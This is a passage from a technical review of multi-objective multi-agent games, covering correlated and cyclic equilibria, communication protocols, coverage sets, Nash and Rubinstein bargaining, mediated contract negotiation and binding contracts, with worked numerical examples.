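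Some cycles are stable. In a *cyclic Nash equilibrium*, every agent repeats a fixed sequence of strategies, and none can gain by switching to another sequence. Suppose two users always receive the same pair of payoffs, and both value the product of the averages, p₁ × p₂. The pair is (10, 2) if both agents play A, (2, 10) if both play B, and (0, 0) if their actions differ. Playing A every time gives a product of 20. If the agents alternate between A and B in step, the average is (6, 6) and the product is 36, and an agent that left the sequence would only turn some rounds into (0, 0). If each agent tossed its own coin, they would match only half the time, for an average of (3, 3) and a product of 9. The agents therefore need shared timing to gain from alternating.

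Cycling through codes does not give the (Im)balancing act an equilibrium, because only the average code over the whole cycle matters and the earlier proof still applies.

### Correlated equilibrium

The economist Robert Aumann proposed *correlated equilibrium* in 1974 for players who can receive signals before they act. An outside device draws a joint action at random from a distribution that everyone knows, then privately sends each player its own part as a recommendation. The device cannot punish players who disobey. The recommendations are in equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying while the others obey.

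Rădulescu and colleagues illustrate the idea with Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or drive on. Each gets 6 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. Without signals, the fairest equilibrium has each driver swerve two-thirds of the time, for an average of about 4.67 each. A device could instead recommend that both swerve in half of cases, that only the first swerve in a quarter, and that only the second swerve in the remaining quarter. A driver told to drive on knows that the other will swerve, so obeying brings 7 instead of 6. A driver told to swerve knows that the other will also swerve with probability 2/3, so disobeying gains nothing, as both options are worth about 4.67. The drivers average 5.25 each because they never crash.

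In ordinary games a correlated equilibrium always exists, and every Nash equilibrium is one. When users apply non-linear utility functions to averages, the answer depends on which results they average. Rădulescu and colleagues distinguish two cases:

- *Single-signal.* The device draws one signal that lasts. Each agent looks at the average payoff vector given its own recommendation. The paper's example is an electricity grid where the price serves as the signal and stays fixed for an hour or more, while agents decide every ten minutes whether to run a task.
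- *Multi-signal.* The device draws a new signal each round, and the users judge the average over all of them.

### One lasting signal

The paper claims that a single-signal equilibrium can exist where no Nash equilibrium does. In its example, the (Im)balancing act, a device recommends (L, M) with probability 0.75 and (R, M) with probability 0.25. If agent 1 is told to play L, obeying gives (3, 1), which is worth 10 to its user. Playing M would be worth 8 and playing R would be worth 10, so agent 1 has no reason to disobey. The same holds if it is told to play R. Agent 2 is always told to play M, so the signal tells it nothing about agent 1's action. It has no reason to disobey either, because M gives an expected payoff of (2.5, 1.5), worth 3.75 to its user, while R gives (1.5, 2.5), also worth 3.75, and L is worth only 1.75.

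In both the preprint and the version that Rădulescu and colleagues published, this check considers only complete switches from one action to another. But user 2 likes mixtures. If agent 2 plays M half the time and R half the time, its expected payoff is (2, 2) and its utility rises from 3.75 to 4, so the example is not an equilibrium if agent 2 can mix actions. Recommending L and R to agent 1 with equal probability fixes the example, so the theorem still holds. Agent 2 then expects (2, 2) from playing M and can't do better, while agent 1 still gets 10 from obeying.

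The repaired example appears to give user 1 a utility of 10 and user 2 a utility of 4, but they can't receive both together, because u₁ + 2u₂ is always 16 in this game and these values would make it 18. The discrepancy arises because the definition evaluates the two agents using different information. Agent 1 knows its recommendation, so the definition evaluates it at (3, 1) or (1, 3). Agent 2 doesn't know which of the two applies, so the definition evaluates it at their average. If the signal lasts, the result stays at (3, 1) or (1, 3), and the users end up with 10 and 3. If the signal changes every round, the average approaches (2, 2), and they end up with 8 and 4.

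A lasting signal must also stay secret. After agent 2 plays M in the first round and sees (3, 1), it can infer that agent 1 played L. It can then switch to R and restore balance, after which agent 1 will want to change its action. The equilibrium holds only while agent 2 can't observe or can't use the results.

The version without M is harder to make stable. The paper has the device recommend all four joint actions with equal probability, which gives user 2 an expected payoff of 3 × 1 = 3 whichever action the device recommends to agent 2. Agent 2 can raise this to 4 by tossing a coin instead of obeying. No other probabilities make the arrangement stable if the device can recommend only single actions. Agent 2 will obey L only if agent 1 is certain to play R, and will obey R only if agent 1 is certain to play L. But agent 1 would then know that the outcome is balanced and would disobey. The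 arrangement becomes stable if the device tells agent 2 to toss its own coin every round and recommends L or R to agent 1 with equal probability. In ordinary games a device never needs to recommend a mixture, since an agent that is willing to mix is also willing to play each action in the mixture.

In the experiments, both agents had to follow the recommendations for the first 500 rounds and were then free to choose. With single-signal scoring, they returned to the recommended actions in both versions of the (Im)balancing act, even though agent 2 could have gained by mixing. The learning rule may explain this in the three-action version. After round 500, agent 2 made only about 100 random choices, about a third of which would have been R. If its estimate for R started at zero, as estimates do in the later study by Ropke and colleagues, it would have reached only about 82% of the true value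 by the end, short of the roughly 88% above which mixing in some R looks better. The agents' return to the recommended actions is therefore weak evidence that they had nothing to gain by deviating. The device also drew new recommendations every round in these runs, so the results depended on scoring each recommendation separately rather than on a lasting signal.

### A new signal every round

Rădulescu and colleagues prove, again using the (Im)balancing act, that a correlated equilibrium need not exist when users judge the average over all signals. Agent 2 can ignore its recommendations and always play the action that best offsets agent 1's average code, which brings the result within half a unit of balance. Agent 1 can ignore its own recommendations and always play either L or R, whichever moves the result at least one unit from balance. In an equilibrium neither agent could gain by doing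 this, so the result would have to be both within half a unit of balance and at least one unit from it, which is impossible. Both agents deviate by switching completely to one action, so the distinction between switching and mixing doesn't matter here.

The experiment gives the theorem less support than the paper suggests. Agent 2 drifted from M towards R, which moved the result closer to balance, but the agents still played the recommended joint actions in about 93% of the last 1,000 rounds. Agent 1 had the larger incentive to abandon the recommendations. Their average payoff was (2.5, 1.5), worth 8.5 to user 1, while always playing L against M would have been worth 10. The proof doesn't depend on whether the agents found that improvement.

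Signals were more useful in the third game, where equilibria already existed. The device recommended (L, L) half the time and (M, M) half the time, and the agents followed its recommendations. Rădulescu and colleagues report average utilities of 14.99 and 5, compared with 13.98 and 4.38 without signals. They calculated these figures by scoring each round separately. If users instead judge the average payoff over all rounds, (3.5, 1.5), their utilities are 14.5 and 5.25, and both still do better than without signals.

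The usual order reverses here once we check mixed strategies. Under one lasting signal, agent 2 can gain slightly after hearing L by occasionally playing M. With a new signal every round, neither agent can gain even by mixing, because the rounds at (M, M) already give user 2 some of the balance it wants. The same recommendations are therefore stable if users average over all signals, but not quite stable if they judge each signal separately.

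### Announcing an action or a strategy

Signals need an outside device, whereas agents that can exchange messages may be able to coordinate by themselves. Ropke and colleagues tested this in repeated two-agent games. In every round one agent led and the other followed, and they swapped roles for the next round. The researchers compared four protocols with learning in silence:

- *Cooperative action announcement.* The leader picks its next action and announces it. The follower adjusts its strategy towards a best reply, and then both play. Each agent has to use one strategy for both roles, so an adjustment that exploits the other agent in one round is open to a counter in the next.
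- *Self-interested action announcement.* The leader again announces its next action, but each agent learns one strategy for leading and a separate reply to every possible message.
- *Cooperative strategy announcement.* The leader announces all its probabilities instead of a single action, and the follower adjusts to those. The leader then draws its action from the announced strategy.
- *Optional announcement.* The leader also learns whether to say anything. The researchers combined this in turn with each of the other three protocols.

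They used the same two utility functions in five games of 5,000 rounds and ran each experiment 100 times. Two of the games were the versions of the (Im)balancing act without an equilibrium. Removing R instead of M gives a third game, with a single equilibrium at (L, M), worth 10 and 3. The fourth offers a choice between two equilibria:

| | Agent 2 plays L | Agent 2 plays M |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays L** | (4, 1) | (1, 1.5) |
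| **Agent 1 plays M** | (3, 1) | (3, 2) |

At (L, L) the users get 17 and 4, and at (M, M) they get 13 and 6. The fifth game has a third action and a third equilibrium at (R, R), where the users get 11.25 and 4.5, less than each gets at (M, M). Ropke and colleagues changed some payoffs from the 2020 version to make these cells exact rather than approximate equilibria.

Without communication, the agents in the fourth game mostly arrived at (M, M), user 2's favourite. Early on, agent 2 played L and M about equally often, so agent 1 estimated the payoffs of M at (3, 1.5) and of L at (2.5, 1.25). Because M looked better on both objectives, agent 1 moved to it before discovering how valuable (L, L) would be. Announcing actions under the cooperative protocol led somewhat more runs to (L, L), because agent 2 could move towards L once agent 1 had announced it. The agents also learned faster in the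 games with equilibria. Announcing whole strategies sped up learning by a similar amount but didn't make (L, L) more common, because a set of probabilities is less precise than a named action.

The self-interested protocol often produced turn-taking. In the fourth game, agent 1 announced L when it led, agent 2 announced M when it led, and the follower agreed each time, so the users' utilities alternated between 17 and 4 in one round and 13 and 6 in the next. Ropke and colleagues confirm that this is a cyclic Nash equilibrium and believe it is the first seen in games of this kind. Measured over the whole cycle, the users get 14.5 and 5.25, the same as with the signals above. In the fifth game, this protocol also led more runs to the inferior equilibrium at (R, R), possibly because learning two equilibria instead of one doubles the chance of learning a bad one.

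When announcements were optional, some pairs in the fourth and fifth games used silence as a signal. One agent always announced its action and led the pair to one equilibrium, while the other never announced its action and led the pair to the second. Many other pairs kept whichever protocol had worked first.

Announcements helped much less in the two games without an equilibrium. Under both cooperative protocols, the agents still mostly played (L, R) and (R, L), although they strayed less from these compromises while learning. Under the self-interested protocol, the most common results were the most balanced and the most lopsided ones. This is probably due to another difference in averaging. A follower evaluates each message separately, while a leader evaluates the average over all its announcements. When agent 2 leads, it can announce L and R equally often, and agent 1 can copy each announcement.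 Agent 2 then values the average payoff of (2, 2) at 4, while agent 1 values (4, 0) and (0, 4) at 16 each. Ropke and colleagues describe the alternation between the two agents' leading strategies as a stable solution. But when agent 1 leads, agent 2 balances the result, so the average over all rounds is still (2, 2), which would be worth only 8 to user 1 if they judged by that average.

When announcements were optional in the self-interested protocol, agent 1 ended up announcing its action in about 80% of the rounds it led, and agent 2 in about 20% of the rounds it led. User 2 already got (2, 2) when both agents were silent, so agent 2 had little to gain by announcing.

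### Knowing more about the other agent

An agent may also benefit from predicting what the other will do or from knowing what its user wants. *Opponent learning awareness and modelling in multi-objective normal form games* (2022) gave agents models of how their opponent learns and tested them in five games. These models helped the agents in games that had equilibria. In games without one, the agents could still converge to an approximate equilibrium. In an approximate equilibrium, some agent could still gain by changing its strategy, so the solution's value depends on whether that gain is large enough for the agent to notice.

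Li and colleagues make a stronger claim for knowing preferences, arguing that an equilibrium exists if agents can see each other's weights, but that the usual notion of equilibrium under private information does not apply if they know only that the weights are uniformly random. The second part is doubtful, because game theorists designed Bayesian games for players who know only the probabilities of one another's preferences, so not knowing the exact weights doesn't by itself rule out an equilibrium. The practical result is easier to accept, since their method outperformed the alternatives in two sets of simulated tasks. It gives a central component access to every agent's preferences during training, after which each agent acts on its own observations and sends no messages. However, all the utilities were weighted sums, so the tests didn't include the preferences that remove the equilibrium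 in the (Im)balancing act.

*Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats agents' preferences as something to coordinate. That may suit agents on one team, but an agent that acts for a separate user can't adopt different preferences just because they are easier to coordinate.

### Why messages cannot hold an agent in place

Exchanging preferences doesn't create an equilibrium in the (Im)balancing act, because the proof that none exists holds even when both agents know both utility functions. More elaborate conversations don't help either, because before each round an agent can send the messages it would have sent anyway and then act differently. Agent 1 can still upset any balance and agent 2 can still restore it, so no way of using messages is stable unless the agents also react to past results.

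In the fourth game, by contrast, agent 2 has good reason to believe agent 1 when it announces L, even if nobody enforces the announcement. If agent 2 replies with L, agent 1 does best by playing L as promised. If agent 1 planned to play M instead, it would want agent 2 to play M too, so it would have no reason to announce L. Talk is enough to choose between equilibria or to take turns because, once the agents have agreed, neither wants to do anything else.

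The protocols that Ropke and colleagues tested go beyond talk, because a leader who announces an action has to play it. They took the idea from *Stackelberg games*, in which a leader publicly commits to a strategy and a follower responds. Their own example shows how much the commitment matters. Both users have the utility p₁² + p₂², and the first vector in each cell belongs to the leader:

| | Follower plays A | Follower plays B |
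|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays A** | (2, 0); (2, 0) | (0, 2); (0, 1) |
| **Leader plays B** | (3, 0); (1, 0) | (0, 1); (0, 2) |

If the leader commits to A, the follower does best by also playing A, and both users get 4. If the leader commits to B, the follower plays B and the leader's user gets only 1. Ropke and colleagues therefore give A as the best commitment, but it is only the best single action. If the leader instead commits to playing A slightly more than half the time, the follower still prefers A, and the leader's user gets almost 6.25.

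Without the commitment, the game has no equilibrium. Once the follower has chosen A, the leader can switch to B and raise its user's utility from 4 to 9. A follower who expects this will play B. The leader then does better by playing A, which makes the follower want A again. Announcing A changes none of these incentives, so the follower has no reason to believe the announcement unless something stops the leader from switching.

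## Negotiation: choosing one joint outcome from many

If something stops agents from backing out of an agreement, they can choose joint behaviour that they wouldn't otherwise keep up. In their survey, Rădulescu and colleagues count this as an advantage of negotiation, because an unstable outcome may be better for every user than the stable ones. But the agents still have to pick one outcome out of many. Rădulescu and colleagues propose that the agents compute a shortlist of outcomes that could be best for some user and bargain over it.

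### Drawing up a shortlist

Researchers call the shortlist a *coverage set*. For every utility function that a user might have, it contains at least one joint behaviour that maximises that function. How much the designer can discard depends on what they know about the users:

- *Pareto coverage set.* If users always want more of each objective but may have non-linear utilities, the designer can discard only duplicates and Pareto-dominated outcomes.
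- *Convex coverage set.* If every utility function is linear, the designer can also discard outcomes that no set of weights ranks first.

Suppose the friends planning a joint holiday have four options. The beach hotel offers nine hours of sun and one museum, the city hotel five hours and twelve museums, a lake village six hours and six museums, and a suburb five hours and four museums. The suburb can be ruled out first, because the city has as much sun and more museums. The lake village stays in the Pareto coverage set, because a friend who insists on at least six hours of sun and then wants as many museums as possible would choose it. But it is not in the convex coverage set, because every weighted sum of sun and museums ranks either the beach or the city above it.

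Although a good compromise is often nobody's favourite, friends with linear utilities lose nothing by dropping the lake if they can alternate. A year at the beach and a year in the city average seven hours of sun and 6.5 museums, which is more of both than the lake offers. More generally, any efficient compromise between two linear users is either a favourite of some imaginary user whose weights lie between theirs or a mixture of such favourites. Rădulescu and colleagues therefore suggest estimating each user's weights, averaging them, and using the outcome that is best under the averaged weights as a default. Agents can negotiate from there for a better deal.

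The shortlist can still be long. Pareto coverage sets typically grow much faster than convex ones as the number of agents rises. In 2019, Rădulescu and colleagues knew of no method for constructing a coverage set for users who average their utilities. In the (Im)balancing act, shortlisting removes nothing, because the objectives always add up to 4 and so no outcome dominates another.

Agents that care about fairness can shorten the list further by treating each agent's interest as a separate objective. They discard a result if another has at least the same total and a more even distribution. To compare (8, 2) with (5, 5), they add the numbers starting with the smallest, which gives running totals of 2 and 10 for the first result and 5 and 10 for the second. The second is at least as high at every step, so they discard the first. This test, called *Lorenz dominance*, assumes that the agents'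 numbers are on a common scale, an assumption that standard game theory avoids.

### Why individual rewards are harder

With individual rewards, the agents may not agree on which outcomes are dominated, so there is no obvious way to combine their shortlists.

One way to narrow the choice is to keep only the outcomes that are undominated for everyone. In Ana and Ben's commute, that leaves the shared taxi and the shared train. It removes the outcome where Ana takes the train and Ben takes a taxi alone, because a shared taxi would cost Ben less and take no longer. But that outcome is the game's only equilibrium, and no other outcome makes either of them better off without hurting the other. Keeping every outcome that is undominated for at least one of them doesn't narrow the choice, because all four qualify.

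In larger problems, there may be no option that is undominated for every party. *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization* (Zhao, Xu and Luo, 2026) gives an example in which two parties choose a point on a map. One wants to be near both (1, 1) and (3, 3), and the other near both (3, 1) and (5, 3). Each party's undominated points lie on the line between its two targets, and the two lines are parallel, so they share no point. If the targets are instead (1, 1) and (5, 3) for one party and (2, 3) and (4, 1) for the other, the lines cross at (3, 2), a natural compromise.

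Zhao and colleagues therefore let each party concede some distance from its own ideal set, and look for points that all parties accept. They use this to grade the shortlists that search algorithms produce, scoring a shortlist higher if it benefits all parties in a balanced way. The parties still have to choose from a shortlist. Rădulescu and colleagues had left open the general question of how to define a coverage set for individual rewards.

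### Nash's bargaining solution

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what deal two rational bargainers should expect to reach. He described their situation by the pairs of utilities they could obtain together and by their *fallback*, the pair they get if they reach no agreement. He then required the chosen deal to satisfy four conditions:

- *Efficiency.* No other available deal is better for both.
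- *Symmetry.* If the situation looks the same from both sides, both gain equally.
- *Independence.* If the bargainers would choose a deal from a large set, they also choose it from any smaller set that still contains it.
- *Scale.* Multiplying one user's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the deal.

Only one rule satisfies all four. If the fallback is (f₁, f₂), the bargainers choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains,

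(u₁ − f₁) × (u₂ − f₂),

among deals that leave neither of them below the fallback.

In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter household goods. Under the rule, Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. By Nash's figures, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. If Bill kept the ball, he would gain 14 and Jack 4, for a product of 56. The gains of 12 and 5 don't mean that Bill did better than Jack, because the two scales are arbitrary. If all of Jack's numbers were ten times as large, every product would be too, and the same deal would still have the largest product.

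The proof first rescales the utilities so that the fallback is (0, 0) and the deal with the largest product is (1, 1). No available pair can then sum to more than 2, since mixing a little of such a pair into (1, 1) would produce a product above 1. All the available pairs therefore fit inside a large square that is symmetric between the two sides and has one edge on the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. If the whole square were available, efficiency and symmetry would require the choice to be (1, 1). By independence, removing the unavailable parts of the square does not change that choice.

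This argument requires the set of available utility pairs to be *convex*, meaning that it contains every point on the line between any two of its members. Nash justified this with lotteries, since tossing a fair coin to choose between two deals gives each bargainer a utility halfway between their utilities for the two deals. This holds for users who average the utilities of the possible results, but it can fail for users who average the results first and then judge that average.

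Suppose two users can agree on a shared result of (3, 1) or (1, 3), and get nothing without a deal. Each values any agreement at 1, plus another 9 if their own objective averages at least 3. One deal is then worth 10 to the first user and 1 to the second, and the other is worth the reverse. The product of their values is 10 either way, so the formula gives two answers. Tossing a coin every round doesn't break the tie fairly, because the average result is (2, 2), which is worth only 1 to each user.

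Reasonable conditions other than those behind Nash's formula can lead to a different deal. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) showed that a different set of four axioms also picks out a unique deal, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. A designer who builds either formula into a negotiation is therefore also choosing a standard of fairness.

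### Alternating offers

Nash's conditions describe the deal but not how the bargainers reach it. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) models the offers themselves. Two players divide a pie of size 1. One proposes a split, and the other either accepts it or rejects it and makes a counteroffer in the next period. There is no deadline, but each period of delay multiplies the value of a share by a discount factor δ below 1.

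A player who rejects an offer becomes the proposer one period later. If proposers get x, waiting is worth δx to the responder today, so the proposer offers exactly that and keeps 1 − δx. Setting x equal to 1 − δx gives

x = 1 / (1 + δ).

With δ = 0.9, the first proposer gets about 53% of the pie, and with δ = 0.5 about 67%. The players agree at once, since each can work out what would follow a refusal. If their discount factors are δ₁ and δ₂, the first proposer gets (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂), so a more patient player gets a larger share. For example, a proposer with a factor of 0.9 facing an opponent with 0.8 gets about 71%. If each period of delay instead costs each player a fixed amount, a first proposer with the lower cost gets the whole pie, and one with the higher cost gets only an amount equal to the opponent's cost.

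When both players have the same δ, the advantage of going first disappears and the split approaches Nash's solution as δ approaches 1. Yildiz's *Nash meets Rubinstein in final-offer arbitration* finds another connection between the two, which may be useful to designers who need a deadline, since whatever happens at a deadline usually favours one side. In Yildiz's model, each side makes one offer in turn, and if they still disagree, an arbitrator must choose the offer with the larger Nash product. If the first offer is too greedy, the other side can counter with a slightly fairer one that the arbitrator would prefer. The first proposer therefore does best by making the same offer as in Rubinstein's game, and the other side accepts it.

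### A bargain in the (Im)balancing act

To apply Nash's formula to the (Im)balancing act, we need a fallback. One candidate is what each agent can guarantee by committing to a fixed strategy, which is 8 for user 1 and 3 for user 2.

As before, let d be the distance from balance, so that u₁ = 8 + 2d² and u₂ = 4 − d². The gains over the fallback are 2d² and 1 − d², and their product is

2d² × (1 − d²).

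This is largest when d² = 1/2, which gives user 1 a utility of 9 and user 2 a utility of 3.5. The available utility pairs form a straight line, u₁ + 2u₂ = 16, so convexity holds. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule gives the same answer, since each user gets half of their largest possible gain. Under Rubinstein's procedure with δ = 0.9, the users get about 9.05 and 3.47 if agent 1 makes the first offer, and about 8.95 and 3.53 if agent 2 does.

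One way to carry out the deal is for agent 1 to always play L while agent 2 plays M about 71% of the time and R about 29%. The average result is then (2.71, 1.29). Each agent would still gain by breaking this deal:

- If agent 1 switches to R, the average becomes (0.71, 3.29) and its user's utility rises from 9 to about 11.3.
- If agent 2 switches to always playing R, the average becomes (2, 2) and its user's utility rises from 3.5 to 4.

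The agents can reduce the temptation by agreeing on a different mix of actions. If agent 2 always plays M while agent 1 plays L about 85% of the time and R about 15%, the average is the same, but agent 1 can get only 10 by breaking the deal. The deal still needs enforcement because they can't remove the temptation altogether: agent 1 can get at least 10 against any fixed strategy, and agent 2 can always get 4.

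The figures of 9 and 3.5 also depend on how we write down the users' preferences. We could measure user 1's utility by d instead of 8 + 2d². User 1 would still make the same choices, because user 1 judges average results and both measures rank those results in the same order. But the product of the gains becomes d × (1 − d²), which is largest when d² = 1/3, so the deal changes to about 8.67 and 3.67 on the original scales.

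Nash's scale condition covers only multiplying utilities by a number and adding a constant, so it doesn't cover this change. When users average utilities, their choices between lotteries reveal the relative sizes of gaps in utility. Users who judge averages treat a lottery as its average result, so their choices reveal only a ranking. A designer who wants to use Nash's formula for them needs another source for the sizes of the gaps.

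### What happens if talks fail

The fallback of 8 and 3 is also questionable. User 1 gets 8 if agent 2 restores balance, and user 2 gets 3 if agent 1 goes to an extreme, but these can't both happen, because u₁ + 2u₂ is 16 whatever the agents do and the fallback gives a sum of only 14. The deal improves on the fallback only because each agent assumes the worst about the other.

The fallback could instead be what would actually happen without a deal. However erratically the agents play, their average results lie on the line u₁ + 2u₂ = 16, where one user can gain only if the other loses. If the agents can react to past results, agent 2 can force balance, so the fallback is 8 for user 1 and 4 for user 2. User 2 already has the highest utility available and would reject any deal that lowered it, so the users have nothing to bargain over.

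Nash avoided this difficulty in *The Bargaining Problem* by assuming that neither side can affect the other without the other's consent, so Bill and Jack can each keep their own goods if they don't reach a deal. The agents in the (Im)balancing act can't fall back on this option, because every action either agent takes changes the result for both.

Nash (1950), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, also modelled negotiation as a non-cooperative game. Similarly, each agent could choose a threat beforehand, meaning what it will do if talks fail, and the result of both threats would be the fallback. In the (Im)balancing act, any pair of threats gives a point on the line, so the deal is the same as the fallback. Choosing the best threat is therefore the same as playing the original game without negotiating, and we already know that this game has no equilibrium in fixed strategies.

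Agents may also have to keep acting while they negotiate, as two firms might compete during merger talks. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* examines alternating offers in which a separate game determines the payoffs in each period without agreement. Rubinstein's result no longer holds in general. If the players are patient enough, there can be many equilibria, some of which waste value. Even fully rational players with perfect information may delay agreement, though some games of this kind still have a single equilibrium with an immediate deal. A game such as the (Im)balancing act would be harder still, because the agents lack an equilibrium even within one period.

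Negotiation helps more when the fallback is clear and leaves room for improvement. For example, if the two commuters with middling weights are stuck on the train, they need only a conversation to move to the shared taxi.

### Searching a large set of contracts

So far, the agents have known which outcomes are available and what each is worth, but a contract with 50 yes-or-no clauses has about 10¹⁵ possible versions, too many to list. Each agent can judge the clauses one at a time if they are independent, but with non-linear preferences, the value of one clause often depends on the others. For example, whether Carla wants a clause that gives her one more taxi ride depends on how many rides the rest of the contract gives her and how much of her budget it leaves.

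*Negotiating Complex Contracts* (Klein, Faratin and colleagues, 2003) simulated two agents negotiating over 100 clauses. A mediator started with a random contract, changed one clause at a time, and kept each change only if both agents accepted it. The agents were *hill-climbers*, which accept only changes that increase their own utility. When the clauses were independent, the final contracts reached 98% of the highest possible total utility. They reached only 87% when the value of a clause depended on the others, with each agent's utility being the sum of random values, positive or negative, for every pair of clauses in the contract. The agents got stuck at contracts that no single change would improve for both, although much better contracts existed.

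The usual method of haggling also works less well when contract clauses are interdependent. *Protocols for Negotiating Complex Contracts* (2003), by the same researchers, tested agents that each started from their own ideal contract and conceded as little as possible at each step. The agents reached an efficient deal when the 40 clauses were independent, but their deals averaged 94% of the optimum when the clauses were interdependent. Negotiation caused more of this loss than the difficulty of optimizing interdependent preferences, since a simple search for one agent's own best contract reached about 97% of what a more powerful method found.

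Klein and colleagues then tried *annealing*, a search method that accepts some steps backwards in order to escape dead ends. An annealing agent accepts a contract that is worse by ΔU with probability e^(−ΔU/T). The "temperature" T starts high and falls over time, so the agent gradually turns into a hill-climber. Two annealers reached 98% of the highest total utility, but it mattered who did the annealing. This table shows how close each agent came to its own optimum, in per cent, with agent 1 first:

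| | Agent 2 climbs | Agent 2 anneals |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 climbs** | 73, 74 | 99, 51 |
| **Agent 1 anneals** | 51, 99 | 84, 84 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent does better by hill-climbing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both anneal than if both hill-climb. An annealer accepts almost anything early on, so a hill-climber facing it moves the contract towards the outcome it prefers. An agent could stop annealing once it detects a hill-climber, but telling the two types apart took several hundred proposals, and the first 100 had already fixed between 40% and 60% of the final total utility.

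The remedy was to move the annealing from the agents to the mediator. The agents could safely remain hill-climbers, while the mediator sometimes pursued a contract that one or both had rejected. Agents could also mark each vote as strong or weak, so that a strong acceptance could override a weak rejection. Total utility rose to about 99% of the optimum. But an agent could gain by calling all its votes strong. An exaggerator paired with a truthful agent reached 93% of its own optimum and left the truthful agent with 66% of its own, compared with 84% each when both were truthful.

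Limiting the number of strong votes didn't solve this, because exaggerators could save theirs for the end. A running limit on overrides worked better, with neither agent ever allowed to be more than three ahead of the other. An exaggerator then used up its overrides on small gains, while a truthful agent used them on clauses that mattered. Against a truthful opponent, an agent got 84% by being honest and 78% by exaggerating. Against an exaggerator, it got 81% and 79%.

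Klein and colleagues conclude that honesty is the dominant strategy under this rule. But they tested only a handful of ways to exaggerate, such as always, at random or near the end, and an agent that learned to exploit the mediator might find one that beats honesty. The method also needed around 800 proposals, compared with around 100 for hill-climbing, and every vote reveals something about an agent's preferences.

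Strategic behaviour can do more damage in other protocols. A common measure of this damage is the *price of anarchy*, the total utility of the best possible outcome divided by that of the worst equilibrium. Two hill-climbers in the table above reach 86% of the optimum, so the price of anarchy there is about 1.16. In *Addressing stability issues in mediated complex contract negotiations*, Lopez-Carmona, Marsa-Maestre and colleagues (2010) analysed an auction protocol they had designed for preferences with many local peaks, and found that its price of anarchy could be high or even infinite. When agreement is hard to find, agents that each pursue their own interest may fail to reach any deal. The researchers proposed changing how the mediator chooses a deal after the agents have submitted their bids, so that the result depends less on the agents' strategies.

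### Small steps can take too long

Cautious agents may prefer to reach a good deal through a series of small trades, each worthwhile in itself. Dunne (2005), in *Extremal Behaviour in Multiagent Contract Negotiation*, studied agents that reallocate resources this way. In the simplest version, each trade moves one resource from one agent to another and must raise the total utility, so that the agent that gains could compensate any agent that loses.

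The agents then cannot reach some good deals. Suppose two agents each hold a time slot that the other prefers. Each values its own slot at 1, the other's at 2, and both together at 2. Swapping the slots would raise the total value from 2 to 4. But if one agent first hands over its slot, the other holds both and the total is still 2, so the agents never make that first transfer.

Even when a series of acceptable trades exists, it may be too long to be practical. Dunne constructed cases in which the shortest series grows exponentially with the number of resources, even though no agent minds receiving an extra resource. Deciding whether a series exists is NP-hard even for two agents, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Dunne also showed that a single deal among k agents can achieve what would take exponentially many deals among at most k − 1, and what no series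 of deals among at most k − 2 could achieve. These are worst cases, so ordinary negotiations may not take this long, but they show that a rule allowing only small, safe trades can't guarantee a good agreement in reasonable time.

### Preferences that agents don't know or won't reveal

Nash assumed that each bargainer fully knows the other's preferences. In practice, an agent may not even know its own user's. A coverage set helps because the user only has to compare the outcomes in it. A friend with linear preferences who can't put a price on an hour of sun may still find it easy to choose between the beach and the city. Klein and colleagues' mediator has a similar advantage, since its agents need only say which of two contracts they prefer and how strongly.

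Software agents have bargained under some of these conditions in the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), a tournament for negotiation programs. Rădulescu and colleagues point to its three-agent negotiations over a set of alternatives as a model for the bargaining step. If each alternative comes with a shared payoff vector, the agents can first drop the dominated ones and then negotiate over the rest. By 2019, researchers in automated negotiation were also studying agents that are uncertain about their users' utility functions and must decide when to ask the users about them. Rădulescu and colleagues thought this work made it realistic to negotiate over a Pareto coverage set, but they knew of no research on agents that negotiate while still learning which outcomes are possible.

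Questions work well when one user, or a team with a single utility function, answers them. Users with conflicting interests may gain by lying. In the (Im)balancing act, suppose agent 2 claims that its user can count on 3.5 without a deal, when the true figure is 3. Nash's formula then gives the users 8.5 and 3.75, so the lie gains user 2 a quarter of a point. If agent 1 alone lies, claiming a fallback of 9 instead of 8, the users get 9.5 and 3.25. If both lie, the claimed fallbacks account for the full 16, so a deal seems to offer no gain. Slightly larger lies would leave no deal that both agents could accept without admitting that they had lied.

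*Mechanism design* tries to set rules, usually including payments, under which each agent does best by reporting its preferences honestly. Rădulescu and colleagues describe such mechanisms for linear utilities and for users who maximise one objective provided that the other objectives reach set thresholds. But these mechanisms typically require a near-optimal solution, which is hard to find when contracts are complex, and they require users to state their preferences exactly. Even an honest patient may be unable to say how many side effects they would accept for a better chance of a cure.

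## Binding contracts: holding agents to an outcome they would otherwise leave

Without enforcement, the bargain worth 9 and 3.5 in the (Im)balancing act lasts only until one agent tries something else. A binding contract can keep the agents to the bargain by removing the actions they would use to abandon it, or by attaching payments to those actions. Rădulescu and colleagues rely on such an obligation when they argue for negotiating over unstable outcomes. They also propose that the agents promise, preferably by contract, to choose only from the shortlist of potentially optimal outcomes.

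### How enforcement creates an equilibrium

A contract that binds either agent to M stabilizes the outcome, because the cycle continues only if both agents can keep moving. The users get 10 and 3 if the contract binds agent 2, and 8 and 4 if it binds agent 1. A compromise such as 9 and 3.5 holds only if the contract binds both agents.

Payments can have the same effect without removing any actions. Suppose anyone who defects in the prisoner's dilemma above must pay the other player a fine of 1.5. A lone defector now gets −1.5 instead of 0, which is worse than the −1 from cooperating. Cooperating against a defector gives −3 plus the 1.5 received, or −1.5, while defecting still gives −2 because the two fines cancel out. Each player therefore does best by cooperating, whatever the other does. Any fine above 1 has this effect, and nobody pays it if both cooperate.

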